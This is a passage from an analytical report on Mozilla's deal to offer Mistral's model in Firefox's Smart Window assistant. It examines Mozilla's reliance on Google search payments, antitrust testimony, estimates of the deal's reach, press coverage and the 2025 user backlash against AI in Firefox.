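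Two of Smart Window's three original models, Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss, were already open-weight before Mistral was added. If Mistral replaced gpt-oss, the number is still two. This complicates Mozilla's contrast between open models and closed-model companies. OpenAI keeps its leading models closed, but gpt-oss, which Mozilla appears to have removed, was as open as its replacement.

### Whether it matters that Mistral is European

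Mistral's clearest addition to a menu of American and Chinese suppliers is that it is European. Some Europeans want a local company to gain users and experience, and would pick its model even if a rival's answers were slightly better. Others worry about relying on companies that answer to foreign governments. Mistral also has American investors, so "European" describes where it is based more accurately than who owns it.

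Picking Mistral in Smart Window only partly addresses the second worry. A French user's question goes first to Mozilla's server, and any web search goes to Exa. Both organisations are American. Mozilla's privacy notice doesn't name the country where its server or the model runs.

Other companies can host a model with open weights, so it need not run in its developer's country. A company in Paris could run Qwen, and one in California could run Mistral Small 4. For someone who mainly cares about where their data goes, the host matters more than the developer. The developer's nationality matters more in the long run, because European models will remain among the choices only if a European company keeps training new ones.

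Someone in France who wanted a European company to run the model for every conversation could use the custom option to connect directly to Mistral's service. Mozilla's server would no longer hide their IP address, and they would still need a Mozilla account.

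## Mozilla's income and reach

Mozilla pays for the chats in Smart Window. Most of Firefox's revenue comes from Google, which pays to be the browser's default search engine (Axios, 2025). Mozilla therefore depends for most of its money on the company that best fits its warning about concentration.

### How much Mozilla depends on Google

Mozilla reported $658.5 million in "Firefox related income" for 2024 in the annual report it published in January 2026. That label is broad and the report doesn't break the figure down, so Google's payment must be smaller.

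Court testimony gives a better idea of how much Mozilla depends on Google. In May 2025, Judge Mehta was deciding on remedies for Google's search monopoly, and the Justice Department wanted to ban Google for ten years from paying anyone to distribute its search engine. Eric Muhlheim, Mozilla's chief financial officer, testified that the proposal was "very frightening" and could put Mozilla out of business. He said Firefox produced about 90% of Mozilla's revenue. In a filing later that month, Mozilla (2025) said the ban would remove about 85% of its annual U.S. revenue. Both percentages suggest that Google provides a very large share of Mozilla's worldwide revenue, though neither measures that share.

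Mozilla had spent five months studying what would happen if it made Microsoft's Bing the default search engine instead. It concluded that many people would switch away from Bing and that those who stayed would search less. Muhlheim also expected Microsoft to pay less once it no longer had to outbid Google.

Mehta let the payments continue, but the government has appealed. In August 2026 Mozilla warned the appeals court that a ban on them could force it out of the browser market, according to TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026).

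Mozilla has an obvious reason to make the danger sound as bad as possible. It has about $1.4 billion in reserves and expects to spend around $650 million in 2026, so if it could use all its reserves, they could cover roughly two years without any income. A ban probably wouldn't close Firefox immediately, but Mozilla would have to find another large source of income or shrink the browser considerably. Mehta remarked at a hearing that Mozilla had hardly any other revenue.

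### Selling one default while warning about others

Mozilla gets most of its income from selling a default setting, though it urges people not to accept defaults. In a paper for Harvard's Kennedy School, Kimmelman lists Mozilla with Apple and Samsung among the distributors that Google paid to lock in its search engine.

The U.S. Department of Justice objects to such payments more generally. In its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), it argues that a monopolist's payments often benefit the companies that receive them without benefiting competition. It says a court shouldn't protect browsers at the expense of competition in search, or let companies "share monopoly rents", the extra profits that a monopoly makes possible. On this view, even if Mozilla spends the money well, that doesn't justify the payments.

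Mozilla replies that its users prefer Google, can easily change the default, and can use other search engines from the address bar. Its agreement with Google isn't exclusive, and Mozilla says it offers more than 50 search providers across its markets. It also points out that it doesn't own Google Search, whereas Apple, Google and Microsoft use their operating systems to promote their own browsers.

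The rest of the reply is about Gecko, the browser engine that the money pays for. Gecko is the code Firefox uses to turn a web page's files into what people see on screen. Apple and Google own the only other major engines. If Mozilla had to give up Gecko, those two companies would have more control over the technical standards that websites follow.

The best part of this defence is that Firefox has its own engine, Gecko. Several of its smaller rivals build on Google's engine, so they wouldn't replace Gecko if Firefox disappeared. This is a reason to fund Firefox somehow, but it doesn't show that paid defaults are harmless.

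The point about switching is weaker, partly because of Mozilla's own research. In 2021 and 2022, Mozilla changed the default search engine from Google to Bing for some Firefox users. About 35.5% of them switched again, most back to Google, and 65% of those who left Bing did so within the first day. Mozilla cites this as proof that its users prefer Google, but the other 64.5% kept Bing. Those who kept it accounted for a much lower share of searches and ad clicks than those who went back to Google, so most likely heavy searchers choose their own search engine and many of the rest use whatever the default is.

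An earlier episode reflects better on Mozilla. In 2014 it made Yahoo the default search engine for American Firefox users to encourage competition, with a guaranteed minimum payment in case the plan went badly. Users complained and searched less, and some left Firefox. Mozilla went back to Google in 2017. A small browser evidently can't force a product on people who dislike it, so Mozilla could push an AI model only so far if its users found it worse.

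Mozilla's position on choice screens is harder to defend. It supports screens that make people choose a browser, but told the court that a compulsory search choice screen in Firefox would be "disastrous". It objected partly because, under the government's plan, Google couldn't have paid Mozilla even for people who actively picked Google, and would have received their searches for free. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't explain why people should have to choose a browser but not a search engine.

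The main evidence for Mozilla's warning about concentration comes from courts and regulators, and its strength doesn't depend on Mozilla's income from Google. Mehta's order also bars Google from using its search contract to keep Mistral out of Firefox, as Mozilla's *Defending an open web* explains.

Mozilla's statements in court about its own size are a bigger problem for the September argument. Mozilla argued for an exemption on the grounds that independent browsers together account for only 2.3% of Google's US search traffic and that, by a government expert's calculation, banning payments to them would shift just 0.6% of Google's market share to other search engines. But if Firefox is too small for its Google default to do much harm to search competition, adding a Mistral option probably wouldn't help AI competition much either.

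Mozilla could answer that the same users are worth more to a newcomer than to a large, established company. A few hundred thousand people would barely change Google's user numbers but could help Mistral get started as a consumer brand. That makes the deal worthwhile for Mistral, though it leaves the market almost as concentrated as before.

### Earning money from AI

Mozilla judges its investments by what it calls a "double bottom line", meaning they should both serve its mission and make money. Its annual report sets two goals for each. The mission goals are for people to have easy access to open AI and for Mozilla's products to offer either trustworthy AI or none. The financial goals are for more responsible technology companies to succeed and for Mozilla's own income to come from more sources.

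Mozilla plans to put about 20% of its 2026 spending, or some $130 million, into AI. That covers product features, tools for developers, grants, and investments in start-ups. Mozilla already holds stakes in more than 50 companies, so some of its AI income could eventually come from investments rather than from Firefox. The annual report contains no forecast of AI income and no explanation of how Smart Window would cover its costs.

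Smart Window could reduce Mozilla's current income. Google gives Mozilla a share of the revenue from searches made in Firefox. Someone who searches Google for headphones might click an advertisement, which would earn Mozilla a little. If the same person asks Smart Window's assistant to compare three pairs, Mozilla earns nothing from Google and has to pay for the answer. Firefox can protect some of this income by sending ordinary searches typed into Smart Window to the person's search engine. Mozilla therefore has a financial interest in how its software distinguishes searches from questions. There is no sign that Mozilla has changed this distinction to earn more, but the incentive will grow if people ask more questions and search less.

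Mozilla has ruled out some obvious ways to make up the difference. It says it will only run advertising that protects people's privacy, and accepts that it will earn less. It could still charge heavy users a subscription, take a commission on purchases, or sell model companies a good position on the menu. Selling positions would make it less dependent on Google, but through the same kind of business that created that dependence. The annual report sets out both kinds of goal in Mozilla's double bottom line but gives no rule for when they conflict, so the double bottom line doesn't settle whether Mozilla should sell positions.

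### Who pays whom for Mistral

Neither company has disclosed whether Mozilla pays Mistral, Mistral pays Mozilla, or they exchange no money at all.

There are hints that Mozilla is Mistral's customer. Mistral promises to keep no data, which would be unnecessary if it never received the prompts, so it probably runs the model itself, and someone has to pay for the computing. AI Productivity's *Mozilla Reveals Why It Picked Mistral-Small to Power Firefox's Shake to Summarize* attributes the earlier choice of Mistral-Small partly to its price of $0.10 per million tokens, though the site is a fairly weak source and the price may not apply to Small 4.

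If it did, a million prompts of 8,000 tokens each would cost $800, not counting the cost of the answers. Even at several times that price, the bill would be tiny compared with Mozilla's search income. A supplier could pay Mozilla much more than that for a good position, depending on how much it wants the users.

How people should take Mozilla's recommendation depends on whether Mozilla pays Mistral or Mistral pays Mozilla. If Mozilla buys Mistral's service, it is recommending a product that it tested and pays for. If Mistral pays for its position, or supplies free computing in return for it, the recommendation is partly an advertisement. A rival with a better model but less money could then lose the position, and Enzor-DeMeo's claim that Mozilla has no incentive to favour one model would no longer be true.

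A paid position for a model in Firefox wouldn't necessarily be bad, because Firefox needs income that doesn't come from Google and people could still pick another model. But they would need to know about the payment to judge Mozilla's advice, and Mozilla could disclose who pays whom without publishing the amount.

### How many people the deal could reach

Firefox had more than 200 million monthly users worldwide in May 2025, including 27 million in the United States, according to Mozilla's court filing, which takes the figures from Mozilla's public dashboard of browser activity. Such counts record active copies of a browser rather than people, so they can count someone twice who uses Firefox at home and at work, and may miss people who have turned off usage reports. Mozilla's annual report still put the worldwide figure at about 200 million in January 2026.

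Firefox once had 32% of the American desktop market, but its share of web use is now small. In Cloudflare's figures for the third quarter of 2026, all browsers other than Chrome and Safari together account for less than 14% of web traffic. That includes Edge, Opera and many others, so Firefox's worldwide share is almost certainly in single digits. In the United States, Firefox and other independent browsers together account for 2.3% of Google's search traffic, which gives only a rough idea of Firefox's share because it measures searches and includes those other browsers.

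Mozilla and Mistral did not give a number of French users when they announced the deal, so any estimate of its reach has to assume a figure. At the American rate of use, France would have about 5 million users. The estimate below doubles that in case Firefox is more popular in France, but uses the American rate for Canada.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox users in the United States | 27 million | 27 million | 27 million | Mozilla's count, May 2025 |
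| Firefox users in Canada | 3 million | 3 million | 3 million | Assumed |
| Firefox users in France | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million | Assumed |
| Share who turn on Smart Window | 1% | 5% | 20% | Assumed |
| Share of those who use Mistral | 20% | One-third | 60% | Assumed |
| **People using Mistral in Firefox** | **80,000** | **About 670,000** | **4.8 million** | Result |

The middle column is calculated as if people divide evenly among the three models on the menu, and the high column as if most of them follow a recommendation. The weakest assumption is the share who turn on Smart Window, since Mozilla hasn't published a figure. Smart Window runs only on desktop computers, so all three results are too high if the 27 million include phone users.

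ChatGPT has a billion monthly users, about 1,500 times the audience in the middle column and 200 times the audience in the high one. If the launch covered every country, the high column's percentages would give Mistral 24 million of Firefox's 200 million users. Even if all of them switched, Mistral would have only a fifth of ChatGPT's audience.

Firefox's small user base limits this deal much more than Mozilla's dependence on Google does. Even if Mozilla published its contracts and found another source of income, its menu would reach only a small part of the public.

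### Influence beyond its own users

Mozilla argues in *The future of the web depends on getting this right* that independent browsers matter "far beyond their market share". There is some support for this. When Apple limited tracking across websites, it publicly thanked Mozilla for the policy that inspired its own. Firefox could likewise show that a browser can offer several companies' models without confusing people or exposing their data.

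Competitors don't always follow a good example, though. Apple sells devices, so it could protect privacy without losing much, but Google would give up an advantage if it let rival models into Chrome's assistant. Brave has offered a choice of models since 2024, and Google hasn't done the same.

Firefox could also help model makers bargain. Muhlheim argued about Microsoft that a buyer pays less when nobody else is bidding, and model companies are in a similarly weak position if only one or two browsers will carry them. But Firefox is too small to replace a place in Safari or Chrome, so a threat to switch to it wouldn't worry Apple or Google much. Mistral may gain more from the experience, because after a year in Firefox it could show another browser maker how its model handles real tabs and French users, which is more persuasive than a benchmark score.

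Mozilla's most useful contribution may be evidence for regulators. Mehta's 2024 ruling against Google described Mozilla's experiments with Bing, and his decision on payments drew on Mozilla's testimony. Mozilla could run similar experiments in Smart Window by recommending different models to randomly chosen users and publishing how many switched. That would test its claim about access more directly than any figures now available, and a few hundred thousand users would be plenty.

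## How commentators responded

The September post drew news stories in several countries but very little argument. Most writers reported the partnership, the model's name and the list of countries. A few repeated Mozilla's warning about concentration, but none seems to have checked it against market shares or asked what the deal would do for people who use other browsers. The post also does not seem to have started a substantial discussion on Hacker News or Mozilla's own forum, although both had hosted long arguments about AI in Firefox the previous winter.

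### Two writers who tried the assistant

Stephen Downes, a Canadian who runs a newsletter about online learning, was one of the few commentators to give an outright opinion. In *Mozilla and Mistral* (Downes, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, he quoted the warning that a handful of closed-model companies could control the browser, the search engine and the model. He agreed, writing "Fair enough," but gave no reasons.

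Downes credited the warning about a handful of companies to Enzor-DeMeo, Mozilla's chief executive, but it comes from the unsigned part of Mozilla's post and is therefore the organisation's position. In his own statement, Enzor-DeMeo worried about a slightly different danger, that of people being "chained to one company's self-serving pipeline".

Downes then tried Smart Window while he was writing. He found it interesting that the assistant remembered his browsing and could tailor its answers to it, but it was wrong when he asked who had written the page he was on. He didn't name the page or the model. If he had Mozilla's post open, the question was harder than it seems, because the byline is "Mozilla" and Downes himself had named the wrong writer. The error could also have come from Firefox, which selects the material the model receives.

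One wrong answer shows a risk for Mistral, but it can't show how good the assistant is and is irrelevant to concentration. In the paid Bing trial, people who stayed often said the product was better than they had expected. A bad first try could just as easily put people off, and they may blame whichever model they picked.

Rudra, writing for It's FOSS two days later, was more positive about the product and more careful about the argument. He wrote that both companies "portray" the deal as pushback against a few large companies' growing dominance of browsers, which reported the claim without endorsing it, but he didn't test it. He also attributed the argument to both companies, although Mistral's own post barely mentions competition. Mozilla had warned of a handful of companies, but Rudra wrote of one company running the browser, the search results and the AI, a description that fits Google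 better and is easier to defend.

Rudra also called Mistral an additional option that gave users more choice. He didn't reconcile this with his own report that Mistral had replaced OpenAI's model, which would not have increased the number of options.

He ended by recommending Smart Window to people who want help with research without the trouble of setting up an assistant. That reason applies to any convenient assistant, including Gemini in Chrome, whoever trained the model. If many readers think the same way, that would be better evidence for Mozilla's claim that access matters than for its claim that people want a choice of suppliers. Neither Rudra nor Downes mentioned that Mozilla depends on Google's money.

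### What the news sites stressed

French journalists mostly treated the deal as a national success. In *L’IA française de Mistral est désormais intégrée à Mozilla Firefox*, Rakt (2026) wrote in Journal du Geek that the partnership also allowed Mozilla to launch its assistant in France. Belfiore, in Clubic, called the French-language assistant a European first and credited it to Mistral in his headline.

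Both commentators credited Mistral on little evidence, because Mozilla had opened the beta to French users two weeks before announcing the deal. They may still have been right, since Mistral's model might have been ready in time for that launch.

Like Rudra, Belfiore attributed the competitive argument to the two companies. He wrote that they presented their deal as an alternative to the large technology groups' ecosystems, one that let users choose their AI model.

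The French financial site Boursorama described Firefox as a search engine in *Mistral va alimenter l'assistant IA du moteur de recherche Firefox* (2026). This common confusion is awkward for Mozilla, which warned that a handful of companies could control the browser, the search engine and the model. Readers who think the first two are the same will miss part of that warning.

The Japanese site 窓の杜 put the most emphasis on independence from the American giants, calling the model an AI option that doesn't depend on Big Tech in its subtitle. That is a fair description of Mistral as a supplier, but it is less true of Smart Window, which also offers a Google model, or of Firefox, which gets most of its revenue from Google.

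Other outlets focused on privacy and languages. Sudhanshu K (2026), in *Mistral AI has partnered with Mozilla to bring Firefox Smart Window*, described the news for PiunikaWeb as "private, multilingual AI", nearly the same wording as Mistral's title. *La startup française Mistral AI et Mozilla annoncent un nouveau partenariat*, published on the French developers' site Developpez, emphasised that Mozilla's servers don't store conversations. It also named the United Kingdom and Germany as the next countries, which only Mistral had done.

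The argument about competition probably got so little attention partly because Mozilla and Mistral published separate versions of the same news. A journalist who worked mainly from Mistral's version would have found privacy, regional languages and a launch schedule, but hardly anything about who controls browsers. Mozilla's version also gave reporters little to check, since it had no market figures and named no rival.

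### The earlier dispute over AI in Firefox

People had argued about AI in Firefox much more fiercely in November and December 2025, about ten months before the Mistral deal. They disagreed about whether Firefox should have an AI assistant at all, so that dispute isn't evidence of what anyone thought of the September post, but it explains why Mozilla talks about choice so insistently.

Mozilla announced the AI Window on 13 November. The next day, the trade publication eWeek covered the objections in *Mozilla Unveils Opt-In ‘AI Window’ for Firefox Amid User Pushback* (2025), and the blogger Rodrigo Ghedin published *I think nobody wants AI in Firefox, Mozilla* in Manual do Usuário. Ghedin noted Mozilla's promise that the feature would be opt-in, but he expected it to be more deeply integrated into the browser than the existing chatbot sidebar. He also pointed to the hostility on Mozilla's forum.

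A Mozilla employee had started the forum thread to ask for ideas. In *Building AI the Firefox way*, Jolie promised more settings for controlling AI but argued that "standing still while technology moves forward" would not help the web or its users. By 18 December the thread had 797 replies. Many later replies attacked Enzor-DeMeo, who had just become chief executive. Slashdot reported that he planned an "AI Mode" with models from several companies.

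A thread like this attracts people with a grievance. One user created an account just to object, and another posted twice within the same run of replies. The comments don't show what Firefox's roughly 200 million users think, and people who threaten to leave may not do so. Some of the arguments are still worth taking seriously.

The best comment, from a user called Dorium, was about competition. Dorium argued that making Firefox more like AI browsers gives people who are happy with those browsers no reason to switch, and removes the reason to stay for people who chose Firefox because it was different. Dorium compared this to Coca-Cola making a drink for people who prefer Pepsi. On this view, Mozilla could offer more models inside Firefox and still reduce the choice of browsers, because one fewer browser would come without an assistant.

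Others wanted Mozilla to offer AI as an add-on that people install themselves. fl0id asked for this in *No AI in the browser*, a separate thread that drew 216 replies. In Jolie's thread, a user called Roninbadger pointed out that Mozilla could then count downloads to see how many people wanted the feature, and quietly drop it if few did. This is a sensible way to measure demand. But many people never look for add-ons, so an add-on would also have given Mistral much weaker distribution than a place in Firefox's own menu.

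Waterfox, a browser based on Firefox's code, joined the dispute in December with a post called "No AI Here". The top comment in a Hacker News thread started by MrAlex94 quotes a passage, apparently from that post, calling large language models black boxes that people "cannot audit". The commenter thought this was inconsistent because the writer had accepted neural machine translation, which is just as hard to inspect. The commenter also believed that many of Firefox's AI features ran on the user's computer.

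That reply works for Firefox's local features but not for Smart Window as Mozilla later built it, because Smart Window's standard models run on other companies' servers. Open weights let researchers test a model such as Mistral's, which partly answers the complaint about auditing, but ordinary users still can't check what happens to their prompts.

The blogger Hidde explained the hostility more calmly in a post about Mozilla's plan for an off switch. He argued that synthetic text has made the web harder to search, and that technology companies have neglected other work to build AI features nobody requested. He also worried that AI was making people value their own critical thinking less. He didn't blame Mozilla for any of this, and praised earlier projects such as Common Voice, its public collection of voice recordings. But he thought people's experience of other companies' AI affects how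 they react to whatever Mozilla releases.

### Anil Dash's reply to the critics

Dash (2025), in *I know you don’t want them to want AI, but…*, answered Ghedin within a day. Anil Dash, an American technology writer, was not a neutral observer, since he had just hosted Mozilla's festival in Barcelona and calls people at Mozilla his friends. He accepted that the forum was overwhelmingly hostile and that people had good reasons to distrust the big AI companies, but he disputed the word "nobody". He wrote that hundreds of millions of people use AI tools every day, and that a great many go to the tools' websites by choice, though employers and software makers push some people into using them.

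Dash then compared the situation with the early 2000s, when millions of people used Internet Explorer because it came with their computer, and put up with its security holes and pop-up advertisements. Firefox's supporters offered those people a safer browser instead of blaming them, even though many supporters never visited the worst sites themselves. Dash thought today's critics should likewise want Firefox to protect friends and relatives who use AI, since scolding them hadn't made them stop.

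The comparison with pop-up blockers is good on motive but weaker on the product. A pop-up blocker removed something almost everyone disliked and didn't need to send the page to another company, while an assistant adds something some people dislike and usually does send text elsewhere. Using ChatGPT also doesn't show that someone wants AI in their browser, as Microsoft has found with Copilot. Dash and Dorium's underlying disagreement is about whether ordinary AI users would switch to Firefox for a more trustworthy assistant. Mozilla could help settle this by publishing how many people use Smart Window and how many of them are new to Firefox.

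Dash also criticised Mozilla for presenting the feature badly. He urged it to add a button that shuts off all AI, and to market Firefox as the best AI browser "for people who hate Big AI". He predicted that only a tiny percentage of users would want the button. Enzor-DeMeo later reported that about 1% of users had turned AI off completely, which fits that prediction, though the figure can't include people who had already left Firefox.

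### Why another model doesn't satisfy people who want none

A menu of models helps people decide which AI to use, but someone who doesn't want any AI has made a different decision, and adding more models doesn't change it. Mozilla partly recognised this in September, when it wrote of whether people have meaningful choice "about AI at all". Its explanation of meaningful choice, however, discussed only switching between providers.

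People who dislike AI in Firefox have several distinct complaints, and adding Mistral helps with few of them.

| Complaint | Effect of adding Mistral | Effect of the off switch |
|---|---|---|
| AI features get in the way | None | Removes those on Mozilla's list of AI features |
| Mozilla should work on speed and security instead | Slightly worse, since staff have another model to test | None |
| Optional features may later become compulsory | None | Helps, because it also blocks future features |
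| Data centres use too much power and water | Little, since Mistral's model also needs one | Ends the person's own use through Firefox |
| AI companies trained models on creative work without permission | None that outsiders can verify, because they can't inspect the training data | Ends the person's own use through Firefox |
| A few large companies control AI | Helps, by offering another supplier | Avoids those companies' models in Firefox but doesn't help a rival |

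Mozilla's argument addresses only the last complaint. Dash wrote that nearly everyone he talked to at the festival held some version of it, finding the technology potentially interesting but the companies behind it awful. For them, a French open-weight model in an independent browser is a real improvement. It doesn't address the objections of people on the forum who called all generative AI theft or a waste of water.

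Mozilla's off switch helps them much more. When Mozilla first promised a "kill switch", Ghedin (2025), in *Mozilla said Firefox will have a “kill switch” that disables all AI…*, repeated a joke that it would turn out to be the "Uninstall" button. Mozilla kept the promise in Firefox 148, within a few months of the dispute, and Downes mentioned in passing that people can always turn the assistant off, as if this were no longer in question.

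One user on the forum asked why Mozilla didn't leave AI off by default instead of making it easy to disable. Smart Window is off by default, but Mozilla's opt-in promise covered only that feature, and another user complained of having already had to turn off other AI components. A user called ALee wanted the code removed altogether, arguing that disabled features still bloat the browser. The switch that disables AI doesn't remove the code, although code that never runs probably slows Firefox very little.

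A user called Entity411 expected Mozilla either to treat silence as consent and eventually turn the optional AI features on, or to say they were off when they weren't. No setting can fully reassure someone who doubts the company that makes it. Firefox's open code offers some protection, because outsiders could discover that the switch had stopped working. Doubters can also move to a browser such as Waterfox, but its developer depends on Mozilla's work on Firefox, so even people who leave Firefox for Waterfox over AI need Mozilla to stay in business.
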